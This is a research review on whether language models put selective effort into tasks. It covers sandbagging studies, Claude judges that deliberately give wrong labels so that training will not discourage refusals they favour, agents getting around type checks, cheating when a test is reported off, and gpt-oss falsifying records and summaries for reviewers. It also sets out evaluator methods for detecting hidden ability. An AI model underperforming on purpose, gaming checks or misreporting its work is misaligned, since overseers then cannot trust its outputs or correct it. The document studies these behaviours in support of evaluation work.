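Of the causes Zhou and Ackerman tested, only the harmful ones clearly affected quality. They removed refusals before judging, so the remaining texts looked like ordinary attempts. Texts written for harmful causes were shorter on average, by 15 words for essays, 20 for grant abstracts and 25 for postmortems. Judged quality fell most for grant abstracts, and the drop for postmortems was small enough to be due to chance.

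The harmless version of the prompt mentioned no sponsor, so mentioning a sponsor could itself have made the texts worse. That seems unlikely, since texts written for sponsored good causes were no worse than those from the version without a sponsor.

The same pattern appears when the user, rather than the cause, seems malicious. Researchers rewrote 494 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical advice, in two ways. In one example, both versions ask the same medical question about a user's 76-year-old husband, who is suddenly slurring his words. The user noticed this while sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive in the control version, and while sorting fake receipts for donations they had been pocketing in the malicious one.

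The researchers excluded refusals and any answer that discussed ethics as much as medicine. The remaining answers to malicious users were shorter, made fewer points and scored lower. But when two answers contradicted each other, the advice to the malicious user was no more likely to be wrong.

Results on other tasks fit this description. Models reviewing scientific literature tended to cite fewer papers for malicious users, though not consistently, and did not make up a larger share of their citations. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, where an answer can't be less detailed, accuracy was the same for both kinds of user. Models that wrote code to train a small neural network also did equally well for both, but the researchers ran few of these tests.

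The effects were small, and HealthBench is known to favor long answers, so the lower scores exaggerate the harm to a patient. A short answer may also be a partial refusal, in which the model leaves out some of the help requested without saying so. To the user, this would look the same as low effort. It would still be selective effort as defined here, but caused by the user's apparent character instead of the task.

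Claims about more serious harm have not held up as well. The security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when told that it was working for opponents of the Chinese Communist Party. Two research groups have since tried and failed to reproduce this.

### When the answer itself has consequences

The promised donations had no natural connection to the essays. In other experiments, researchers tell the model that its score or answer will directly affect what happens to it or to future models, and the effects have been much larger.

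An early set of tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. In the original scenario, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, a model learns what will happen if it scores well. The tests varied that consequence in 1,011 ways. When the prompt encouraged the model to reason about a goal, its accuracy averaged 79 percent, but fell to between 18 and 24 percent for some consequences that would restrict its autonomy or limit its abilities. For some that would improve its abilities, accuracy was 96 or 97 percent.

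These tests are weak evidence that Claude was protecting something it valued. When Claude wasn't encouraged to pursue a goal, the consequences had a smaller and less consistent effect on its scores. The consequences that lowered scores in arithmetic didn't reliably do so in geography or vocabulary, although differences in difficulty may partly explain this. Claude's ratings of how significant each consequence was had almost no correlation with its scores (−0.03), so, as in the writing experiment, what it said about an outcome was a poor guide to how it performed.

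Later work suggests that some models underperform in such scenarios because they misunderstand the request. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues gave models a math test and a file that said a score above 50 percent would lead to "unlearning," meaning that developers would remove the ability. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5 percent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 percent. R1's reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a good or bad score. After the researchers clarified in the scenario that nobody was asking for a bad score, the rates fell to 4.2 percent for R1 and zero for o3.

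Adding one sentence to say that the goal was to measure the model's full ability worked much less well, and R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. In some of those runs, it noted the sentence but treated the file as more important. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the underperformance in both models. A critic disputes this for o3, citing more thorough tests in which the model's behavior did depend on the consequences.

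Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the results of Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They had models judge 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI models, and others involved a system for monitoring citizens. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant."

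The standard prompt told the judge that developers would use conversations labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. A correct label would therefore discourage refusals that the judge might approve of. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 percent. When the prompt instead said that developers would train against conversations labeled "compliant," the rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 percent, although the conversations and the correct label were the same.

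Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant," considered the consequences of that label, and then gave the opposite one. This is deliberate underperformance in the broad sense, since these judges had identified the right answer. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "secretly withholding full effort on any tasks."

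Part of the problem was the question's loose wording, which let a judge argue that refusing a bad order counts as obeying a higher rule. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview mislabeled only 6.7 percent of cases, but it returned no valid label in 75.6 percent, mostly because it openly declined. Even with an explicit option to decline added to the original wording, Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 percent of cases.

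Models from other companies mislabeled far less often in the standard version, at rates of 11.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues chose conversations about values that Claude models tend to hold, so the other models might mislabel more often in conversations about their own values.

### Why harm matters and rankings mostly don't

In most of these experiments, models did less or worse work when it seemed to serve something harmful, but did not work harder for the good causes they ranked highest. Training could explain this, because developers teach models to hold back when a request looks harmful, and a model that doesn't refuse might still hold back a little. This habit would make answers less thorough but not wrong, as happened with the medical questions, and it would not make a model write better for pandas than for cockroaches.

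Open models modified not to refuse also gave thinner answers to malicious users, which complicates this account. The modification may have removed open refusals but left a subtler caution in place, though nobody has shown this. A habit of caution also seems too simple to explain the Claude judges' behavior, since some of them considered what effect a label would have before choosing the wrong one.

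Preferences may instead influence effort too weakly to show up against the training that makes models helpful, which Slama and colleagues suggest as one interpretation of their results. If so, the effects should be small, follow the direction of the preference, and grow with its strength. Models B and C fit this prediction on the reading test, but Model D moved the other way. In the writing experiment, larger gaps in utility didn't bring reliably larger differences in quality. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a small effect, though, and neither study used today's most capable models, whose preferences may be stronger.

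Zhou and Ackerman favor a simpler explanation, that the rankings don't motivate the model. When a model picks one outcome over another, it may only be answering a question about which is better. Someone can believe that a malaria charity does more good than an opera house and still take equal care on a quiz that benefits either one. This explanation fits the writing experiment best.

The blog post goes further and suggests that rankings which look misaligned, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, are probably not a safety concern, but that doesn't follow. A model with such a ranking could give biased advice on foreign aid even if it wrote every essay equally well. In the reading study, the models' donation advice tracked their rankings almost perfectly, because giving that advice meant expressing the ranking.

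The choice of outcomes makes it hard to decide between these explanations. In three of the four groups, even the lowest-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving one cockroach or one person from Norway. A model that ranks them low has no reason to write a bad essay. Fitted utilities have no natural zero, so the rankings can't show where "less good" turns into "bad." Models might hold back only for outcomes they oppose. The blog post reports worse writing for policies, the only group with outcomes that a model might oppose.

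*Motivation in Large Language Models* found a similar asymmetry with prompts meant to raise or lower motivation. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. But discouraging prompts may work partly as instructions to do less, just as an appeal to try hard is an instruction to do more.

The most plausible explanation for how well models work for donations and for malicious users is that they have learned to be cautious about harm, and that their preference rankings don't motivate them. A better test would use outcomes that a model opposes but that no developer trained it to avoid. If the quality of its work fell for those too, caution about harm would not be enough to explain the pattern.

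### A preference about causes is not a preference about tasks

The models in these experiments had preferences about who would benefit from their work. Wang and colleagues found that models have preferences about the work itself, avoiding long, tedious lists and favoring questions about concepts. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a model does worse work on a task it would rather avoid.

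In the equation for the clerk, effort depends on the expected reward, m·b, minus the dislike of the task, d. Promising money to a favorite cause is meant to raise b, but it made almost no difference in the writing experiment. The experiment kept the task the same, so it couldn't measure d, and a clerk who doesn't care which charity the employer supports may still dislike filing.

A promised donation can also fail to motivate a model for reasons that don't apply to a dull task. To work harder for the donation, the model has to value it, believe it will be made and connect it with the quality of its work. A model that tends to cut corners on long lists can do so without any of this reasoning. Finding that good causes don't affect effort is therefore weak evidence that models work equally hard on tasks they prefer and tasks they don't.

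If a model does worse work when the work benefits a harmful cause, that is poor evidence that task preferences don't produce selective effort. Alphabetizing two hundred words harms nobody, so caution about harm gives a model no reason to do it badly.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* makes the same distinction between tasks and outcomes in a reply to a reader who cited *Motivation in Large Language Models*. It adds that a model's report of how much it likes a task may in effect be a prediction of how well it will do. If that's right, models could prefer the tasks they are good at, and their preferences would match the quality of their work without affecting it. To rule this out, an experiment has to make a task less attractive without making it harder, which is more difficult to design than a change to the name of a charity.

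## Experiments that change how long, dull or closely checked the work is

Other researchers have directly varied how burdensome the work is and how likely a model is to get caught, for example by making a repair job longer or by switching a test back on. Swapping one charity for another leaves both unchanged.

### Self-rated motivation and the quality of answers

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, five models rated how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The tasks ranged from writing programs to counting from one to a billion. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between first and second ratings. Programming tasks scored high and repetitive ones low, and a task's category accounted for 68 percent of the variation.

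The models did the tasks in separate conversations, and GPT-4o graded their answers from 1 to 7. Ratings given before the task correlated with these grades at 0.33, and ratings given after it at 0.41, so they account for about 11 and 17 percent of the variation in graded performance, respectively. The higher correlation is less impressive because the model could see its own answer by then and could judge how well it had done.

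The correlation doesn't show that models do better work when they are motivated, because it compares different tasks, and the type of task affects both the model's rating and its score. The collection included 169 tasks that need a body and 70 that a model ought to refuse. A model will probably rate such tasks low and score badly on them, however hard it tries. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens, so the longest and most repetitive jobs were bound to look unfinished.

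The study's figures fit the suggestion that such ratings are partly forecasts of success. When the models rated parts of their motivation separately, the overall rating correlated at 0.78 with confidence in doing the task and at −0.74 with fear of doing it badly. The correlations with performance don't adjust for confidence or fear. The study also didn't measure effort very separately from results, since the judge's effort score correlated at 0.81 with its quality score. A judge that sees only the answer can't easily tell whether a model that failed had tried hard.

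Some of the pattern may reflect how people talk about work. The models' motivation ratings correlated at 0.47 with survey participants' guesses about how motivated a typical person would be. For instance, the models claimed to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter.

The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than current models, so even a clear result might not apply to current ones.

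### Ten ways to introduce the same task

The second part of the study is more informative because it keeps the task the same. The researchers placed one of ten short statements before the task. Eight were meant to motivate the model with promises, encouragement or threats, and two were meant to discourage it. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the statements.

| Statement before the task | Self-rated motivation (1–100) | Judged performance (1–7) | Judged effort (1–7) | Length in tokens |
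|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 5.58 | 534 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| Promise of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Threat of punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| The effort is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

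The discouraging statements lowered everything measured, though the one about futility is close to an instruction, since it ends with the claim that there is "no point in trying hard."

The motivating statements raised the models' self-rated motivation but rarely improved their work. Of the 40 comparisons (eight statements across five models), judged performance rose significantly in only one, when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told it was in a competition. Judged effort rose significantly in five comparisons, four of them also with Gemini. The promise of $1,000 raised self-rated motivation but lowered judged performance in all five models. The threat of punishment lowered judged performance the most on average, though more than half of that drop came from Llama 3.1.

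If the ratings measured something that drives effort, raising them should have improved the answers. But the two threats, which raised the ratings most, led to some of the worst answers. This weakens the case that the earlier correlation was causal.

However, the baseline had no added statement, so part of the harm may come from putting any odd remark in front of a task. A baseline with a neutral remark of the same length would have shown whether it does.

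The same statements had a much larger effect on which task the models chose. Given two tasks, they picked the one with the $1,000 reward 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the reward. They picked a task 12.5 percent of the time when it was called futile. The researchers stopped each model after it announced its choice, so the choices and the graded answers come from separate runs. Even so, the result is evidence against predicting effort from choices, because the reward made the models much more likely to choose a task but did not make them do it better.

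### A longer repair job

In an August 2026 experiment, researchers varied only the amount of work, not the kind. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, a Python program containing type errors, which are places where the code may handle the wrong kind of data. The model had to set up an automatic check that blocks any changes while type errors remain, fix the errors, and then save its changes. The program had 10, 51 or 258 errors, with 100 runs at each level.

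| Errors | Fixed the errors and saved | Got around the check | Quit without saving | Quit without a single edit | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The fifth column is part of the fourth, and the few runs missing from each row neither quit nor saved anything.

When the number of errors rose from 10 to 258, the number of quits rose from 58 to 76, which is more than chance would usually produce. How the model quit changed more. The share of quitting runs in which it had made no edits rose from 2 percent to 93 percent, and it gave up after about a third as many steps.

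Cheating did not detectably increase, but with 100 runs per level, the experiment could only detect a change of at least about 19 percentage points. The table also separates cheating from quitting more clearly than the runs justify, because some of the abandoned runs came close to task gaming. The prompt had told the model to fix any errors, but in these runs it pointed out that the check had blocked its changes, took this as proof that the check worked, and reported the job as done.

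A dislike of long, dull repairs would explain these results, but so would the way success was defined. If each repair earned its own reward, a longer list of errors would be no reason to fix fewer of them. Qwen did less work on the longer job, which fits a reward for finishing the whole job better than a reward for each repair. If each repair succeeds 99 percent of the time and only a complete set counts, the chance of finishing is 90 percent with 10 errors and 60 percent with 51. With 258 errors it is only 7 percent, so even someone who enjoyed the work might give up.

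The experiment also limited each run to 100 steps, too few to fix 258 errors. The runs that quit typically ended around step 17, so the limit can't have stopped them, but it made success impossible for the rest. Qwen3-Coder-30B does not reason before it acts, so the results may not hold for models that do.

### What partial credit changed

The researchers then repeated the 258-error job with a paragraph about grading at the end of the prompt. Under one version, only a complete repair would earn credit, while under the other, credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed. The researchers changed nothing else and gave no actual reward.

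In the runs mentioned earlier, the model began a verified repair 1 time in 100 with all-or-nothing grading, 2 times when grading wasn't mentioned, and 41 times with partial credit. The increase therefore came from the promise of partial credit rather than the mention of grades. Twelve runs in each version got around the check. None of the 41 attempts completed the repair, although one got down to a single remaining error, and 18 of the partial-credit runs hit the step limit in the middle of a repair.

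The economic theory predicts this result when a piece rate replaces a prize for finishing. The result also shows that the model could do more of the work than it had been doing, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation for the untouched code.

It is less clear that the model was responding to a reward. The promise of $1,000 added a reward without changing the task, whereas the promise of partial credit changed what counted as a good result. Fixing 50 of the 258 errors achieved nothing under the original prompt, because the check would still block the changes, but it was worthwhile under the new one. A model with no interest in credit could read the new prompt as a revised instruction to fix as many errors as possible.

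A second study found a similar effect on cheating. It gave DeepSeek v4 Pro, a much more capable reasoning model, a small programming puzzle with six tests, one of which was wrong, so an honest solution would pass five. The model cheated to pass the sixth more than ten times as often when passing only some of the tests earned no credit as when it earned partial credit.

By being honest, the model loses one sixth of the reward if there is partial credit and all of it if there isn't, so theory correctly predicts more cheating without partial credit. But if the model were weighing how much reward it would lose, it should also have cheated more when an honest attempt earned a smaller share, and it didn't. It apparently reacted only to whether an honest attempt would count as a total failure.

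In one version of the puzzle, letting DeepSeek ask the user a question also cut cheating from 12.2 to 0.4 percent. The original setup gave it no legitimate way to pass, so the high cheating rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

### Other kinds of long or hard work

Reasoning models often do the opposite of what Qwen did. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how long people and six open reasoning models spent on the same puzzles. On one set of visual puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, which suggests that some people gave up early. The models wrote more when they failed. Their failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, without adjusting for puzzle difficulty.

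Length is a doubtful sign of diligence here. After adjusting for length, the failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained more hedging, and failures on another set of problems were more repetitive, so the models may have been stuck rather than persistent. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so successes are compared with failures by different models. Still, the results don't support the idea that models stop thinking when a problem gets hard.

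Qwen saw "258 errors" before starting the repair job, whereas a puzzle comes with no such count, and a reasoning model finds out how hard it is by working on it. Each repair is also a separate step at which the model could stop, while thinking for longer about a puzzle requires no new decision to act.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, found that agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a job than early on. The paper attributes the drop to agents increasingly reusing code and results from earlier in the job, which leaves less to do. The agents also check less, which lets early mistakes survive. The drop therefore comes partly from efficiency and partly from carelessness, neither of which requires the agents to be tired or reluctant.

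Models also write less than requested when asked for a long piece. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o wrote 326 words of a requested 1,000-word analysis. It wrote 988 when also told to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, so it was capable of a much longer answer. But with the same added instruction, its answer to a request for eight items shrank from 299 words to 269. The study used only three requests, and it made the models' word choice more random when it added the instruction, so the instruction alone may not explain these changes.

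### When somebody is going to check

The study of DeepSeek v4 Pro provides the clearest test of whether a model puts in more effort when its work is more likely to be checked. The researchers asked the model to speed up a program that draws charts, without changing the charts, and to submit the work only if it reached a target. Most models reach the target about one time in three. The project contained notes that the automatic test of speed and accuracy was temporarily off.

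In 2 of 77 runs, the model noticed the gap, changed the charts to gain speed, and submitted the result as a success. The researchers resumed one of these runs many times from just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was back on, the cheating disappeared. A similar notice that the test was still off had little effect, so the model seems to have responded to the test's reported status rather than to being reminded of tests. The experiment shows that the chance of a check can matter, but not how often it does, because it starts from one unusual run.

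In another run the check had no such effect. The computer was busy, the timings varied, and none of them met the target. DeepSeek reasoned that the program would probably be fast enough on a quieter machine and submitted it. In continuations from a point shortly before that decision, it submitted the work 73 of 96 times with the test off and 55 of 57 times with the test on. It reasoned that it could try again if the test failed. If a model can fail a check without penalty, the check gives it no reason to be careful, and the model may even rely on the check instead of checking its own work.

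The reviewer's ability also affects how often a model takes shortcuts. In a version of the 258-error job, DeepSeek left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. The researchers then added a reviewer who would undo unsatisfactory work and make the model start again. Shortcuts became less common, but the drop was smaller when the reviewer was a simple text-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. The model often guessed what the script would search for and wrote something that would pass.

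*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes the same habit, based on Fu's experience of training and testing such agents. The agent guesses which tests an evaluator will run, writes a few easy ones of its own, and stops as soon as they pass. Fu gives no counts, but says that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models. Fu also says that forcing the agent to continue helps a lot, which suggests that the agent was able to do better work when it stopped.

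Checking the wrong thing can lead a model to cheat more and hide it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cheated in 41 of 98 runs of a guessing puzzle that can't be solved reliably without cheating. When told that a reviewer would read the record of its guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and falsified the record in 26 of those. When it had to write a summary for the grader, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and in 46 of those the summary described a legitimate method. The model put its effort into what the reviewer would see. On the repair job, however, it took steadily fewer shortcuts as the promised review covered more of the work.

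### Watching without consequences

The clerk's equation implies that a check with no consequences should have no effect. Two studies that tested notices alone fit this fairly well, although neither directly measured effort on a task.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) added hints to questions and recorded how often models mentioned them in their reasoning. The rate rose from 20.7 to 21.8 percent when the models were told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

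Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. When the prompt said that someone was recording and evaluating the debate, the models' vocabulary became about 24 or 25 percent more varied between the first round and the last. The increase was 17.7 percent when the prompt described an audience of researchers who weren't evaluating the debate. The audience version produced the longest messages. The notice of monitoring changed the models' vocabulary without making their messages longer.

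These notices lack the consequences in the DeepSeek study's notices, but the models, tasks and behavior measured also differ. A proper comparison would use one task and vary the check and the consequence separately.

### Reacting to a number

In the code-repair experiment, Qwen ran the checking program and got the details of all 258 errors, but never used them to estimate how long the repairs would take. The researchers doubt that it weighed costs and benefits at all. They suggest that a large error count triggers giving up, much as a full inbox might make a person give up.

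Several details support this reading. One added paragraph made attempted repairs far more common, although the code was the same. Qwen mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs and in 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, so it mentioned grading more often when it did less work. Qwen is a non-reasoning model, so it may have taken the grade into account without writing about it, but there's no sign of a calculation. The amount of partial credit made little difference to DeepSeek's behavior, which also looks more like a reaction to the word "failure" than a trade-off.

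The same explanation works less well for monitoring. DeepSeek responded differently to a notice that a test was on than to a notice that the same test was off. In another experiment, researchers let gpt-oss-120b choose how closely a grader would review its finished work. It nearly always chose the review that would miss the problem after runs in which it had cheated, and always chose the thorough review after a run in which it had fixed the errors properly. A fixed reaction to words such as "grader" can't explain this difference, because the words were the same in both cases.

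There is good evidence that burden acts as a cue for Qwen, but weak evidence that oversight does for stronger models. These findings don't conflict, given how much the models differ.

The repair experiment can't show whether Qwen was reacting to the number of errors or the amount of work, since each additional error needed about one more changed line. One faulty definition can set off hundreds of error messages and take a minute to fix, while ten unrelated errors may each need a redesign. If Qwen abandoned the first job and attempted the second, it would be reacting to the number. Users would be left with broken code whatever the cause, but the remedy would differ. Splitting a long list into short ones might help a model that reacts to a large number, though it wouldn't reduce the total work.

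### Disliked, or just difficult?

None of these experiments measured both how strongly a model prefers to avoid a task and how hard it works on that task with difficulty held constant. *Motivation in Large Language Models* comes closest, since it has ratings, choices and graded work for the same models. But its correlations are across tasks of very different difficulty. It also varied the framing while keeping the task the same, but ratings and performance were no longer linked under the motivating framings.

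The repair experiment used the error count as a stand-in for aversion. The researchers never offered Qwen a choice between the short job and the long one, or between either job and something else. More capable models tend to avoid longer tedious lists when they have a choice, but nobody has shown that Qwen3-Coder-30B does this with type errors. Fixing 258 errors is more tedious than fixing 10, but it also involves more chances to make a mistake and a lower chance of finishing. The table could have looked the same even if Qwen preferred fixing type errors to every other kind of work.

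The DeepSeek experiments varied oversight and credit within a single job, so they provide no evidence about differences between jobs. The researchers list as an open question whether models try less on tasks they are averse to.

They also found models doing far more than anyone had asked. Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to speed up the chart program after a notice that the project had been dropped and no further work was necessary. When asked what a small computing environment was for, it took an average of 13.6 steps, and as many as 80, to find out, while DeepSeek averaged 4.9. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to effort like the clerk's tiredness. Any reluctance would have to be limited to particular kinds of work.

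Economic games give researchers more control over the cost of effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one agent pays to gather information that mainly helps the next agent, and the others can barely observe whether it tried. In an earlier game by Kirshner and colleagues, which the paper cites, models playing workers chose how much costly effort to make, and their behavior moved closer to the theoretical prediction when they deliberated more. Such games can test whether a model responds to incentives as theory predicts. But the rules set the cost of effort, so the games can't show whether a task like alphabetizing two hundred words is itself burdensome for the model.

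## How an evaluator can test for selective effort

To test whether a model puts less effort into tasks it prefers less, an evaluator has to measure its preferences and its effort on the same tasks and control for difficulty. Researchers have already built the parts of such a test. They have also developed ways to detect hidden ability, mostly to catch deliberate sandbagging.

### Matching tasks in pairs

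The evaluator first measures the model's preferences by giving it pairwise choices in conversations separate from the work. Slama and colleagues did this for possible recipients of donations. They also asked each model to rank the same entities alphabetically. The models did so almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences, so the models could follow ranking instructions and weren't ranking arbitrarily.

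A task can land at the bottom of a ranking by chance, so the evaluator should pick tasks using one round of choices and confirm the preference in a second round. Gilg and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained their probe on one round of choices and tested it on an independent round with different tasks.

The evaluator next needs pairs of tasks that are equally hard but not equally preferred. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to choose scientific work over real estate work, so one pair might be alphabetizing 200 titles of scientific papers and alphabetizing 200 headings of property listings. The two tasks take about the same amount of work, and a program can check both equally well. The evaluator still has to confirm that the model prefers one of them. The more alike two tasks are, the weaker that preference is likely to be, which makes good pairs hard to find.

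The model's ordinary scores are a poor guide to difficulty, because slacking on an easy task makes it look hard. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results of many test-takers instead. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. In their version, the chance that a model passes an item is

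P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability 1 passes an item with difficulty 0 about 73 percent of the time if a is 1, and 88 percent if a is 2. Two tasks on the same scale with the same a and b are a good match.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies have similar preferences. If nearly all of them put less effort into property listings, the method will overestimate how hard the listings are. An evaluator can check the difficulty independently by looking at how long people need for each task.

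The model then does both tasks in every pair, at a fixed effort setting and with no alternative offered. The evaluator records the scores and several proxies for effort, such as reasoning tokens, steps and final checks, and records refusals separately.

Finally, the model does the same tasks after a strong instruction to try hard. The instruction has to work on the kind of task being tested. In the writing experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, an appeal for more care reliably improved the essays, grant abstracts and postmortems of all seven models, but the translations of only four. If one of the other three failed to improve a translation, an evaluator could infer little about how hard it had been trying before.

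Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to effort. In a contest to detect sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried various system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that some that seemed irrelevant could raise the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. The evaluator therefore needs a third version of the prompt, with neutral text of the same length as the effort instruction.

### What a ten-point difference would prove

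Suppose the neutral text changes nothing and the other two versions give these invented results:

| Tasks | Score with ordinary prompt | Score with effort instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispreferred | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Preferred | 78% | 80% | 2 points |

The difference in gains is (82 − 70) − (80 − 78) = 10 points.

Comparing gains is safer than relying on the 8-point gap or the 12-point gain alone. The gap under the ordinary prompt could mean that the dispreferred tasks were slightly harder, and the 12-point gain could come from an instruction that helps on everything. Subtracting one gain from the other removes both problems, as long as the instruction doesn't help more on harder tasks.

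Percentages can exaggerate such a difference because a high score has less room to rise, so it is useful to check the odds too. The odds of success nearly double on the dispreferred tasks, from 2.3 to 4.6, and rise by 13 percent on the preferred ones, from 3.5 to 4.0. The dispreferred tasks therefore gain more on both scales.

If the difference held up in a large sample, it would show that the model had left more of its ability unused on the dispreferred tasks. Lack of skill couldn't explain the whole shortfall, since the model solved more of the same tasks when told to try. The effort proxies might help explain it. For example, the model might check its list in 40 percent of dispreferred tasks and 70 percent of preferred ones without the instruction, but in 90 percent of both with it.

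The result would not prove that preference caused the shortfall, because weaker grading of property listings in training could also have produced it. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has to change the preference while keeping the task the same.

Gilg and colleagues shifted a model's choices by telling it that it adored a subject or by steering its activations. An evaluator could test effort the same way. If a model sorted property listings better after reading that it adored property, preference would become a more plausible cause of selective effort. But the model might also take extra care because it is playing the role of a property enthusiast, which is closer to following an instruction. Steering avoids the role-play, but the direction used for steering also affects refusals, so it may change more than the preference.

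The ten points also wouldn't show that the model underperformed on purpose, because an effort instruction can correct a careless habit too. Equal gains wouldn't rule out sandbagging, since a model trying to do badly could ignore the instruction on both kinds of task.

### How many trials are enough

For a simple comparison of two success rates, the number of independent trials needed in each arm (each of the two conditions) is approximately

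n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The table starts from 89 percent, close to Model C's accuracy in the reading test by Slama and colleagues.

| Drop from 89% accuracy | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 16,000 |
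| 2 points | about 4,100 |
| 5 points | about 730 |
| 10 points | about 210 |

For the one-point drop, the bracketed sum is 0.0979 + 0.1056 = 0.2035, so the test needs 7.84 × 0.2035/0.0001, or 15,954, trials per arm. A common shortcut uses 89 percent for both arms and gives about 15,000. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of trials, because the formula divides by the square of the drop.

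Detecting a difference in gains takes more trials than this because the difference combines four success rates, each with its own sampling error. In the example, the four p(1 − p) terms add up to 0.689, so detecting the 10-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.689/0.01, or about 540 trials for each of the four rates. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 13,500 trials for each.

Using the same tasks under both prompts can reduce these numbers. McNemar's test, a standard method for such paired data, uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose that, across 100 tasks, the effort instruction turns 12 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. The test statistic is (12 − 2)²/(12 + 2) = 7.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If the counts are instead 25 and 15, the net gain is still 10 percentage points, but the statistic is only 2.5.

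Taylor and colleagues used this test to decide which of their password-locked models counted as sandbaggers. The password had to raise a model's score on some evaluation by at least 10 points, and the McNemar result had to be significant with 100 samples.

Repeated runs of one task count for less than runs of new tasks, because their results tend to agree. If a model always sorts one list correctly and always fails on another, the twentieth run of each adds almost nothing to the first. For k tasks with m runs each, the runs are worth about

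k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The number ρ measures how closely runs of the same task agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. With 200 tasks, 20 runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 4,000 runs are worth about 381 trials. Even a thousand runs per task would bring the total only to about 400.

An evaluator with a limited budget should usually spend it on more pairs rather than extra runs. Extra runs make the results for those 200 tasks more precise, but they can't show how the model treats property listings in general or whether a few odd lists produced the result.

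### Scores below chance and favorite letters

Other methods look for signs of hidden ability in a model's answers. The clearest sign would be a score far below chance, because the model would have to know the right answers to avoid them so often. In 2026, *Below-Chance Blindness* tested whether small models score this way when told to underperform. Three models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10 percent, and a score had to fall to about 6 percent to count as clearly below chance.

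The check for below-chance scores in *Below-Chance Blindness* flagged none of the 12 scores from models told to underperform, the lowest of which was 15.6 percent. It also raised no false alarms when the models received an ordinary prompt or a warning that the test was high-stakes. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to underperform. They scored as low as 2.4 percent when told to pick the least likely answer instead, which shows that they could avoid right answers but didn't treat "deliberately underperform" as a request to do so.

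The third model, Llama-3-8B, did worse by favoring options E and F. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, checked whether it was choosing those letters or the answers that happened to stand there. The study rotated the options and measured how evenly the model spread its answers, using normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

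In this formula, pᵢ is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one.

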